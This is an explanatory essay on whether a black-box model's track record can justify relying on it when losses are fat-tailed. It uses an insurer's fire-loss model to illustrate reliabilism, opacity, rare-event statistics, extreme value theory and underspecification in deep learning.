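# Can a Track Record Alone Justify Trust in a Black-Box Model When Outcomes Are Fat-Tailed?

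## What the question asks

People can come to trust a predictive model by examining how it works or by comparing its predictions with what happened. For many models, only the comparison is possible, because no one understands their workings well enough to tell when they will fail. The question is how much trust a good track record justifies in such cases. It concerns both statistics and philosophy, and it is hardest to answer when a few rare outcomes, which the record may not contain, account for much of the harm.

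Suppose an insurer covers factories, warehouses and a few oil refineries. After each fire, a model uses the first day's reports to predict what the insurer will eventually pay. It has made 1,000 predictions, all within 10% of the final bill. Those fires cost at least $100,000 each and $400 million in total, and the most expensive cost $30 million. The insurer has never had a refinery fire, which could cost $2 billion. Nobody, including the vendor, can explain how the model makes its predictions. The claims manager must decide whether to set money aside based on the prediction alone. The question is what the track record justifies her in believing about the model.

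The model's track record is its past outputs compared with what happened, here the 1,000 predictions and the 1,000 final bills. The model is a black box, or opaque, meaning that she can observe its outputs but cannot examine its workings in a way that would show her when it will fail. Trusting the model means relying on it, that is, acting on a prediction without checking it some other way. People rely on bridges and thermometers in this sense, which involves no view about anyone's honesty or good will.

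### Reliability as a ground for belief

The natural answer is that the manager may believe the predictions because the model is reliable. Process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, supports this answer. Goldman (1979) first stated the view in *What Is Justified Belief?*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes it as the most widely discussed reliabilist approach to justification. Goldman compared ways of forming beliefs. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation are wrong much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning are mostly right, and people regard the more reliable processes as conferring justification. He set no exact rate of success and did not require perfection, nor does the believer have to know why the process works. Goldman had in mind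 processes inside a person's head, but the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys later applied a similar test to computers, as Durán recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. On this view, if the fire model is reliable, the manager's belief in its next prediction is justified even though she cannot explain how the model reached it.

Goldman's condition concerns what a process tends to do, and a thousand past fires are only evidence of that tendency. He wrote that people "simply assume" a process will keep producing true beliefs about as often as it has so far, both in the long run and in realistic situations that haven't arisen. That assumption is harmless for eyesight in daylight, but the manager wants to know whether it holds for the fire model.

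Goldman also conceded that one can define a process broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability changes with the choice. The same software has 1,000 successes if the process is "predictions of industrial fires" and no record if it is "predictions of refinery fires." He thought that people ordinarily define processes broadly, but admitted that he had no precise rule for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, and local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. The manager has decent evidence of global reliability, but she needs local reliability when a refinery burns.

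In the same paper, Goldman observed that a belief about a population is better justified when it comes from a random or varied sample than from a narrow sector. The thousand fires in her record are a large sample, but they come from a narrow sector because each was $30 million or less.

### What makes a model a black box

Under Humphreys's influential 2009 definition of opacity, as Durán quotes it, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process", roughly everything that bears on whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys compared long computations with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can survey a proof and decide which steps matter to the theorem, but no human can examine and justify every element of a long computation. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social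 Externalities of LLMs*, describes a process as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the steps from input to output in time to act.

On this definition, opacity is relative to someone, so a model may be more opaque to the insurer than to the vendor. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, observes that accounts that follow Humphreys typically attribute opacity to the limitations of the people involved. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition is too narrow.

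A finer account starts from what there is to know. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, begins with the fact that scientists depend on systems whose opacity they often cannot eliminate. Creel then separates three kinds of transparency, any of which a system can have without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Deep neural networks usually lack it. An engineer with the network's weights and an input image can trace the numbers through thousands of units and still not learn what rule the training produced.
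- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries the algorithm out. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages found coding errors of which their field had been unaware.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and no reading of the code will reveal that.

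A model can therefore remain a black box even after its code is published. If the vendor gave the manager every weight in the fire model, the manager might still learn nothing about refineries.

Philosophers disagree about what to do next. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists must stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters in evaluating it, but would not give up the search for transparency. Often nobody can independently verify a computed result, and seeing some of the process then offers a way to catch behaviour the designers did not expect. The refinery manager is in this position because she has no past refinery bills to compare with the prediction, so she has a reason to want transparency, though the model is still opaque to her.

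### Fat tails

How much the missing refinery matters depends on how the losses are distributed. Human heights cluster around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the tallest adult man on record as 272 cm and the shortest as 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. City populations vary far more. New York had 8 million people at the 2000 census and Duffield, Virginia, which the Guinness Book listed as America's smallest town, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. No adult is ten times taller than the tallest in a sample of a thousand, but a sample of a thousand towns may well miss a city ten times larger than any in it.

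A distribution is fat-tailed if very large outcomes are common enough to dominate totals and averages. Usage varies. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, keeps the phrase for power laws and other extreme cases, and says "thick tails" for milder departures from the bell curve. The power law is the main case here. Above some smallest size x_min, the chance that an outcome X exceeds x is

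P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. (Newman's α describes the density of the distribution and is larger by one, so the figures below subtract one from his.) He put the tail exponent for US cities at 1.3. The classic finding for cities, Zipf's law, is an exponent close to one, as *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) recounts.

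The difference between an α of 1.3 and an α of 1 matters because the mean is finite only when α is above 1. Divide outcomes into bands, each running from some size to ten times that size. When α is 1, the outcomes in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below and one-tenth as common, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. Because there is no last band, the mean is infinite. When α is above 1, each band adds less than the one below, and the mean is α/(α − 1) times x_min. The variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. It is infinite when α is 2 or less, a higher threshold than the mean's, because an outcome ten times as large adds about a hundred times as much to it. By Newman's estimates, eight of the twelve quantities he surveyed have infinite variance, and three of those, including the intensity of wars, also have an infinite mean.

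Any real sample has a finite average, even when the distribution's mean is infinite. Newman explains that the averages of repeated samples would then differ enormously, so the average of one is not a reliable guide to the next. The table applies his formulas to a record of 1,000 outcomes.

| Tail exponent α | Chance of exceeding a size ten times larger falls to | Typical largest of 1,000 (multiples of x_min) | Share of the long-run total from outcomes larger still | Mean | Variance |
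|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 10 | 1% | finite | finite |
| 2 | 1/100 | 32 | 3% | finite | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1/16 | 316 | 32% | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 1/10 | 1,000 | no finite total | infinite | infinite |

Suppose the insurer's losses have a tail exponent of 1.2. The largest of 1,000 fires would then typically cost about $32 million, so the manager's record would look ordinary. Yet nearly a third of the long-run cost would come from fires bigger than any she has seen. Insured losses do have limits, but even if every loss stopped at $2 billion, that share would still be about 23%.

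She does not know that α is 1.2, and it is hard to estimate from her data because information about the tail comes from the largest outcomes, and any record has few of them. Newman also warns that some very broad distributions are not power laws. For example, the areas of US wildfires span six orders of magnitude but may follow a power law only up to a cutoff.

Fat tails also change how a very large total is likely to arise. If two adults have a combined height of four metres, both are probably around two metres tall, but if two fires together cost $400 million, one was probably enormous and the other ordinary. Taleb states the general result that when a sum of fat-tailed outcomes is very large, it has the same magnitude as its largest member.

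### Three questions in one

"Is it reliable?" can mean that the model seldom errs, that its errors are small, or that it will keep performing as it has. A model can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another.

The manager has good evidence about how often the model errs. She has seen no miss of more than 10% in 1,000 fires, and if later fires come from the same source, a statistician can use that count to calculate a frequency bound, an upper limit on the rate of such misses.

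A low error rate does not limit how large a single error can be. If the model's predictions level off at $30 million because its data included nothing larger, the insurer would set aside $1.97 billion too little for a $2 billion fire. That error would be about fifty times the $40 million maximum for all the errors in the record combined, but it would raise the error rate only from zero to one in 1,001. Even the possibility of such a loss, too rare to appear in the record, can greatly change the average (the mixture argument).

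Humphreys raised this as an objection to reliabilism. He called such failures "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and held that one of them can be reason enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable. Durán gives the example of face-matching software that has an excellent history of identifying suspects and then names an innocent person. He still defends reliabilism. If the error does not recur when the user runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may be bad luck, and she may keep her good opinion of the algorithm. If it does recur, she should look for a fault in what he calls reliability indicators, which include the technical testing of the software, the science built into it and the scrutiny of other researchers. This defense may well save reliabilism, but it relies on evidence from outside the track record. Durán accepts the need for such evidence when he discusses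 a neural network whose makers claimed to detect criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. He does not think accuracy was enough, and the network had nothing else to recommend it.

Engineers who test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, have begun to measure the frequency and severity of failures separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) record how often an agent breaks a constraint and how bad the consequences are when it does. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average. But their severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while fat-tailed harms have no such limit.

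The future may also differ from the record. The rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its engineers had reused software modules that worked in Ariane 4 without adequately checking them against the new rocket's flight dynamics. The horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number that had to hold it. In Durán's other example, face-recognition software is used on a population that has started wearing surgical masks. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the conditions of the record and the conditions of use. The manager could face it too, if her clients began storing large batteries in their warehouses. But the $2 billion refinery fire requires no shift, because it can come from the same distribution as the thousand fires before it and be missing from the record only because it hasn't happened yet.

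Doubts about whether the future will resemble the past may bring to mind an argument David Hume made in the eighteenth century. He argued that no run of past observations can prove that the future will be like the past, because any argument from experience to that conclusion already assumes it. On his view, all learning from experience lacks a non-circular justification, even the expectation that bread will nourish us tomorrow as it did today.

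Hume's doubt applies equally to every record, but the manager needs to tell records apart. She can grant that induction works in general and still ask what a record of this kind supports. Eamon Duede's argument that past success alone cannot justify relying on deep learning in science bears on this narrower question. A tailor who has measured a thousand customers can learn nearly all she needs to know about her future customers' heights. The manager can learn a good deal about the next warehouse from a thousand fires, but very little about the refinery.

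## What a record can prove about how often and how much

### Counting misses

The manager's 1,000 predictions without a miss of more than 10% do limit how often the model can miss. Call the chance of such a miss on any one fire p. If the fires are independent, n predictions in a row will be free of misses with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line where the record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring, which means solving

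(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the solution is p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 predictions without a miss, the manager can say with 95% confidence that the model misses on no more than 0.3% of fires. Here, 95% confidence means that someone who always sets limits this way will set them too low for at most 5% of records. A single miss would have raised her limit to about 4.7/n.

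This calculation doesn't use the sizes of the losses. A miss counts once whether it costs $50,000 or $2 billion, so the rule works as well for fat tails as for thin ones. If the manager counts fires larger than any in her record instead of misses, the same equation applies, and she can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of future fires will cost over $30 million. But the equation doesn't limit how far above $30 million those losses could be.

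The rule requires independent trials. Suppose the thousand fires came from 20 clients with 50 fires each, and the model tends to get either all of a client's fires right or none of them. The manager then has about 20 trials, and her limit is 14%. The rule also requires future fires to come from the same distribution as past ones, so a change in the mix of clients would invalidate it. Even when both conditions hold, the limit is an average over all kinds of fire. If refineries account for one fire in 1,000, a model that is wrong about every refinery fire can still have a miss rate of 0.1%, well within the limit.

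### Why the average escapes

If a process has losses that average 10 units, adding a loss of 10 million units with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per observation raises the average by 100, to about 110. The chance that 1,000 observations contain no such loss is 0.99999^1,000, or about 0.99. An observer with 1,000 observations will therefore almost always be unable to tell the two processes apart, although the average loss is eleven times larger in one than in the other. If the added loss is ten times rarer and a hundred times larger, it raises the average by 1,000 and is even less likely to appear.

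This is the mixture argument, and it applies to a model's errors as well as to losses. The errors in the manager's record total at most $40 million, or $40,000 per fire. Suppose one fire in 5,000 is a $2 billion refinery fire whose loss the model underestimates by $1.97 billion. Those fires add $394,000 to the average error, about ten times the average in the record, and a record of a thousand fires has an 82% chance of including none of them. Funds that sell options can build up attractive records in much the same way.

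Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no statistical ingenuity gets around this. Without some restriction on the tail, no useful confidence limit for the average exists. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for data that can be arbitrarily large in either direction, and the proof is the mixture argument in general form:

1. Suppose a rule turns any record into an interval that contains the true average at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution.
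2. Pick any number at all, say a trillion. Mix the actual distribution with a tiny chance of a loss so large that the average becomes exactly a trillion.
3. The rule must work for the mixture too, so at least 95% of the records drawn from the mixture must yield an interval containing a trillion.
4. But nearly all records from the mixture are ones that the original distribution could equally have produced. The rule sees no difference, so its interval must contain a trillion almost 95% of the time under the original distribution as well. Making the added loss rarer and larger removes the "almost."

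The choice of a trillion was arbitrary, so the interval must contain any given number with 95% probability. Its expected length is therefore infinite.

Because losses cannot be negative, a rare, enormous loss can raise their average without limit, but nothing comparable can lower it. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, construct tests that can show, with no assumption about the upper tail, that the average of non-negative data is above a given value. For example, if losses average 1 unit or less, at most half of them can be 2 units or more, since otherwise those losses alone would push the average above 1. Ten losses of 2 units or more in a row would then have at most one chance in 1,024, so seeing ten is strong evidence that the average is higher than 1. No argument of this kind gives an upper limit, which is the impossibility that Chen (2023), in *Notes on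 The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out to show. The manager can therefore prove a lower limit on the model's average error, but not the upper limit she needs.

Textbooks nevertheless give a confidence interval for an average, based on the central limit theorem. If the variance is finite, the averages of larger and larger samples come to follow a bell curve. But how large the samples must be depends on the distribution, and no size is large enough for every distribution. Knowing that the variance is finite therefore doesn't help unless we also know how large it is. In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) give the example of a sample of 200 from a population in which a rare group, such as catastrophic insurance claims, makes up about 1.5%. A typical sample looks like a bell curve with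 a small spread, even though the three or so members of the rare group account for much of the true variance. By the rule of three, a group that makes up 3/200 of the population has about a 5% chance of being absent from the sample altogether.

As Hammouda and colleagues explain, statisticians have estimators of the average that are about as accurate as possible for any distribution with finite variance, even when the variance is unknown. But the size of the error still depends on the variance, so the manager may have an excellent estimate of the average loss and be unable to show from the record that it is excellent.

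### What outside knowledge buys

Solving this problem requires information from outside the record. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) requires an upper bound, known in advance, on some moment of the distribution, such as its variance. A cap on the largest possible loss is a stronger assumption but easier to understand.

*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the theorem of Bahadur and Savage no longer applies when losses are capped. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid limit. If every loss lies between 0 and M, the true average is no more than M√(3/(2n)) above the sample average in at least 95% of records. For 1,000 fires, that margin is 3.9% of M. The manager's sample average is $400,000, and her margin would be $1.2 million with a cap of $30 million or $77 million with a cap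 of $2 billion. Hoeffding's margin is often wider than necessary because it has to hold for the worst distribution that fits under the cap.

She can do better by combining the cap with the frequency bound. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of fires cost more than $30 million, and none costs more than $2 billion, so fires above $30 million add at most $6 million to the average. That limit is still fifteen times the average in her record, but only the cap comes from outside the data. The limit depends on the cap, which might come from policy terms or the value of the largest refinery. Seismologists argue about the largest possible earthquake for a similar reason.

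A bound on the variance also works. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity falls more than k standard deviations from its mean at most 1/k² of the time. The average of n independent losses has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss. Setting k² to 20 puts the true average within σ√(20/n) of the sample average in at least 95% of records, or within 0.14σ for 1,000 fires. The difficulty is that a record can understate σ. The fires in the manager's record cost between $100,000 and $30 million and average $400,000, so their standard deviation cannot be above $3 million. If she used it as σ, her margin would be at most about $420,000. But if one fire in 5,000 is a $2 billion refinery fire, the true σ is about $28 million and the margin is $4 million.

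Chebyshev's margin also widens quickly as the required confidence rises, and is seven times as wide at 99.9% as at 95%. Hammouda and colleagues list the best methods for a known variance. These need the variance just as Chebyshev's does, but their margins widen by only about half over the same range.

A power law assumes more than either of these, because it fixes the shape of the whole tail, and it buys more. For a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law all the way down to x_min, one can work out how much of the average comes from outcomes rarer than some probability q. The size that outcomes exceed with probability q is x_min × q^(−1/α), and the outcomes above it average α/(α − 1) times that size, just as all outcomes together average α/(α − 1) times x_min. Multiplying by their probability q and dividing by the overall average leaves

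share = q^(1 − 1/α)

With q at 1 in 1,000 and x_min at $100,000, as in the manager's record, the results are:

| Tail exponent α | Long-run average fire | Share from the costliest 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1.1 million | 53% |
| 1.2 | $600,000 | 32% |
| 1.5 | $300,000 | 10% |
| 3 | $150,000 | 1% |

If the power law's exponent, α, is 1.2, the costliest fires, too rare to appear in a typical thousand, make up a third of the long-run total cost. A typical thousand would therefore average about $400,000, as hers did. If all her fires follow the power law, she can estimate α to within about 0.07 either way, which puts the true average between roughly $460,000 and $900,000. That range is far narrower than any she could get from a cap or a variance bound. But real data often follow a power law only above some size. If only her 50 largest fires do, the plausible range for α runs from about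 0.87 to 1.53. The average is infinite when α is 1 or less, so her record would no longer put an upper limit on it.

### Extrapolating past the largest observation

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a particular shape in the tail. Its central result for this purpose, from the 1970s, concerns the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold u. For a very wide range of distributions, as the threshold rises, these excesses come to follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

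P(X > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ, a ξ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means outcomes have a maximum. An analyst picks a threshold, discards everything below it, fits ξ and β to the rest, and then uses the fitted distribution to estimate the sizes of outcomes rarer than any in the data.

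The manager might set her threshold at about $1.2 million and keep the top 50 fires. If the fitted curve has an exponent of 1.2, it implies that one fire in 10,000 will cost more than about $215 million. Because an exponent estimated from 50 fires is uncertain, that figure could be anywhere from $70 million to $1.6 billion.

Those numbers also depend on the assumption that the tail above $30 million continues the pattern of the tail below it. The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, and $1.2 million may be far too low for it to apply. She cannot check the assumption from the record, for the reason given in the mixture argument. Adding the loss of 10 million units to a distribution leaves 99% of thousand-observation records unchanged, along with any curve fitted to them. She also has a physical reason to worry, because a refinery contains much more fuel than a warehouse and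 burns differently.

Statisticians have proved a related limit on estimating the tail exponent. Real tails only approximate a power law, which biases the estimate. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) shows that a confidence interval meant to hold across a broad family of such tails has to allow for the worst bias in the family. The paper builds such intervals by assuming an upper bound on the bias.

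A recent method applies this extrapolation directly to black-box models. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction. Suppose the model has made 1,000 predictions on cases outside its training data, and the next case is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the cases was equally likely. The next error then has at most one chance in 1,001 of being the largest so far. A margin as wide as the largest past error will therefore cover the next outcome at least 99.9% of the time, however the model works. This rate is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for refineries in particular. If a regulator asks for 99.99% coverage, conformal prediction returns an infinitely wide margin, which is correct but useless.

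Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, replace the infinite margin with an extrapolated one. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of past errors and estimate the error that the model will exceed only once in, say, 10,000 cases. Because that estimate is uncertain, they use the upper end of its confidence interval as the margin. In simulations with as few as 1,000 past errors and confidence levels up to 99.999%, the plain estimate often gave margins that were too narrow. The cautious version was wide enough almost everywhere, even around a deliberately poor model. At the most extreme setting, however, the preferred method of calculating it failed in up to 85% of runs, and a substitute had to be used. The simulated data came from bell curves and a standard fat-tailed distribution, which all have the regular tails that the theory requires, so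 the simulations could not test that assumption.

Pasche and colleagues also tried the method on the river Aare, which has flooded Bern several times. They used ten years of daily data to set margins for next-day forecasts of its flow, then checked those margins against the following 38 years. At 99.99% confidence, the ordinary conformal method gave infinite margins, while theirs gave finite ones that the river exceeded no more often than that confidence level allows.

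The test is encouraging but weak at the 99.99% level, because a perfectly calibrated margin would fail only about 1.4 times in 38 years. By the rule of three, even 38 years without a failure would show only that failures occur on fewer than one day in 4,600, and only if the days are independent. The data also stop in 1999, because a major distribution shift followed.

They acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. They add that nobody can prove such a guarantee for extrapolations beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

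### Taleb's fourth quadrant

If a record cannot show how large losses might be, one response is to structure decisions so that they depend only on how often losses happen. Taleb (2009) recommends this in *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant*. He classifies decisions by whether their payoffs are simple, depending only on whether something happens, or complex, depending also on how large it is, and by whether the outcomes have thin or fat tails. Taleb considers forecasts safe to use in three of the four combinations and dangerous in the fourth quadrant, where payoffs are complex and open-ended and outcomes have fat tails. A bet on whether the model's next prediction will be within 10% has a simple payoff, so the manager needs only the rule of three to judge it. Deciding how much money to set aside for a refinery fire puts her in the fourth quadrant.

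His evidence comes mostly from financial markets. In 56 years of daily figures for the S&P 500 share index, a single day supplied 79% of the sum used to calculate kurtosis, a standard measure of how fat the tails are. Kurtosis calculated the day before would have been quite different. In bell-curve data of similar length, the largest day would supply only about 0.6% of the sum. Crises also had no typical size. Across the markets he studied, rises of more than 5 times the average daily move averaged 6.5 times that move, and those of more than 10 times averaged 14.

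An insurer can limit its losses even though it can't change the distribution of fires. If a reinsurer agrees to pay everything above $30 million on any one fire, the insurer is out of the fourth quadrant. Fires above that size, at most 0.3% of the total, then add no more than $90,000 to its average cost per fire, compared with $6 million before. The reinsurer now bears the risk of the larger losses, so the insurer is protected only if the reinsurer can pay. Taleb also warns that many capped claims can still add up to a loss so large that the caps hardly matter.

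He later applied the distinction to forecasters' records. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) argues that skill at yes-or-no questions need not carry over to decisions where size matters, and that under some distributions a good yes-or-no record may even be a sign of worse results in those decisions. His earlier paper gives the example of Morgan Stanley, a bank that foresaw a credit crisis but still had to be rescued because it did not foresee how large the crisis would be.

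Taleb says extreme value theory "works better on computers than in the real world" because everything depends on the tail exponent. In some 40,000 estimates from economic data, the average error in the exponent was more than 1, and a smaller error can multiply the estimate of expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. He concludes that relying on even the best available model is dangerous in the fourth quadrant, and that having no model should be better than using just any model.

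An insurer that covers refineries cannot fully follow that advice, because it has to set a price, which requires forecasting losses. Taleb had told forecasters to find other work, and an actuary replying in Forecasting & Futurism (2009) proposed that the profession treat his criticism as a challenge to improve. The cautious margins of Pasche and colleagues are one such improvement, because they widen when the exponent is uncertain. But they offer no protection if the tail changes shape beyond the largest recorded loss. To guard against that, the insurer would need to know about the refineries themselves, as well as their past losses.

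## An argument about deep learning in science, and the replies

Scientists face a version of the claims manager's problem. They use deep neural networks to predict protein shapes, pick out candidate drugs and classify images, and they sometimes treat a network's output as a finding that they can't check any other way. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) says he thinks scientists can be entitled to believe such a finding, but that the network's past accuracy alone doesn't entitle them to, and neither do the reasons people have for relying on telescopes, simulations or human experts.

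### The case against brute induction

Brute induction is Duede's name for inferring that a process is reliable from its past success and nothing else. One could appeal to the success of deep learning in general, but he sets this aside because nobody knows how many attempts to train a good network have failed. A better candidate is the record of one particular network on test data, which researchers set aside at random before training. The network has not seen those cases, so each one it gets right counts in its favour. His argument against relying on this record alone runs roughly as follows:

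1. The same training procedure can produce many networks that are equally accurate on test data but behave differently in use.
2. Real data are often fat-tailed. The range of possible unusual cases is so large that a test set containing many of them still misses many others.
3. To weed out the networks that will fail, researchers would have to see what each one has learned, and deep networks are too opaque for that.
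4. Test accuracy therefore doesn't tell researchers under what conditions their network is reliable.
5. Unless they can establish those conditions, they are not justified in believing that it is reliable.

Goldman required only that the process be reliable. Duede also wants to know what justifies a scientist in believing that it is, which the scientist needs to know before deciding to use the network. The argument does not imply that any network is unreliable.

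### Fifty networks with the same score

The evidence that equally accurate networks can differ comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because many pairs of numbers satisfy it.

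Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate that difference from early data, but not β and D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.1 perday, so infections double about every seven days. D could be 1 day and β 1.1, or D could be 20 days and β 0.15. Both fit the early data perfectly, but the model predicts that 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second.

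Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same images. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices made during training. On the standard test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test poorly predicted its score on the pixelated images. Even on the standard test, two copies with the same accuracy classified 16% of the images differently. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, their answers differed about half the time.

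The team found the same thing in a medical system. Ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetics differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had almost the same calibration, meaning the match between predicted probabilities and true rates of disease, on familiar cameras but quite different calibration on the new one. A larger image classifier, trained on far more data, was more accurate than ResNet-50 but still underspecified. Its copies all scored about 86.2% on the standard test, but their accuracy on low-contrast images had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

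In a more familiar kind of failure, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks predicted cancer in the data, any network with the best possible test score would have used them, and every copy would have had the same flaw. When training is underspecified, by contrast, a sound network may be among the 50, but researchers can't identify it from the test scores.

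### Telescopes, simulations and experts

People rely on many things whose workings they do not understand, and Duede considers whether the usual justifications could extend to networks.

Some instruments use a physical process that their users need not understand. In a Geiger counter, a passing particle frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of refraction, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists knew about pH. According to Duede, these people had good reason to think that an unbroken physical process connected the instrument to what it measured. Once they had found the conditions in which the instrument worked, they could rely on that process. A neural network also runs on a physical machine, but its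 reliability depends on the mathematical function it has learned, and no law of nature connects that function to the phenomenon it models.

Theory justifies trust in other instruments. A computer simulation of a double pendulum has no physical link to any pendulum, but its users know the equations of motion, the numerical methods that solve them and the conditions in which those methods work. Although nobody checks every step of a long run, someone could in principle do the calculation by hand and justify each step. A neural network's users know its arithmetic just as well, but they can't say when the principle it implements applies because they don't know what that principle is.

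Trust in experts is a third model. A physicist may accept a theorem that she can't prove because the mathematician who announced it is well regarded and reviewers have checked the proof. These are good reasons only because a proof exists and other mathematicians can examine it. Duede is willing to suppose that networks have reasons for their outputs, but nobody can examine those reasons. Some techniques estimate how an output would change if the input changed slightly, but researchers still have to guess at the reason from the network's behaviour, which they don't have to do with their colleagues.

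Both the physical and the expert comparisons are open to doubt. Galileo's contemporaries also learned by testing where their telescopes worked, and those tests carried over to new cases largely because few conditions affect a lens. If a thermometer is accurate at a hundred temperatures between freezing and boiling, it is unlikely to be far off at one in between. An image network responds to thousands of pixel values at once, and no one can test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. The contrast between instruments and networks may therefore depend less on physics than on how much of the range of possible conditions tests can cover.

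*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An experienced bird-watcher recognises a species at a glance but cannot explain how she did it. Reliabilists say she is justified and a novice who guesses correctly is not. The example doesn't refute Duede, because he is writing about scientific claims, for which experts do have to produce evidence. But people accept some expert judgements without examining any reasons.

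Duede thinks that calling reliance on deep learning unjustified is too pessimistic, given what deep learning has achieved. He expects the justification to come from experiments on the networks themselves, in which researchers study a network's behaviour much as they would a natural phenomenon. He describes these methods as immature but promising, and says philosophers have yet to work out the kind of justification they provide.

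### What fat tails do to a test score

The claim about fat tails needs more care than Duede gives it. Suppose a fifth of the cases a network will handle in use are of kinds absent from its training data. If researchers draw the test set at random from the same source as the cases in use, about a fifth of the test cases will also be of such kinds, and the network's score will already include its mistakes on them. By the rule of three, a network that gets all 10,000 independent test cases right will, with 95% confidence, err on no more than 0.03% of future cases from that source. This limit holds however many kinds of unusual case there are.

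Underspecification does not undermine the limit either, because the limit applies to the network that researchers tested, whatever others they might have trained. If they trained many networks and kept the best, the failed attempts do raise the limit, but not by much. Suppose the manager's vendor trained 50 versions of the fire model, tested them all on the same 1,000 fires and sold her one that had no misses. To allow for 50 chances at a lucky record, she can divide the 5% by 50 and solve (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.001, which raises her limit from 0.3% to about 0.7%. A million versions would raise it only to 1.7%.

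Duede needs a further assumption to reach his conclusion. Either open-ended losses or a distribution shift would be enough, because a limit on the error rate protects against neither. Shifts are common in science, where researchers often want predictions for molecules or materials unlike any they have studied. As an example from nature, Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. Dragonflies sometimes land in pools of oil, which polarise light more strongly, and a long record of finding ponds does not prevent this.

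Duede also describes fat-tailed distributions as having undefined variance. This is true of one of his examples, the Cauchy distribution, but a power law with a tail exponent above 2 has finite variance. His argument doesn't depend on the claim. Kinds of image or molecule are not numbers, so a distribution over them has no variance.

### Which process has the record?

Whether a new case counts as a shift depends on how one describes the process that produced the track record. Goldman conceded this difficulty, and in 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used it as an objection to reliabilism, calling it the generality problem. Reliabilism can't be used to determine whether a belief is justified until someone specifies whether to describe the process broadly or narrowly.

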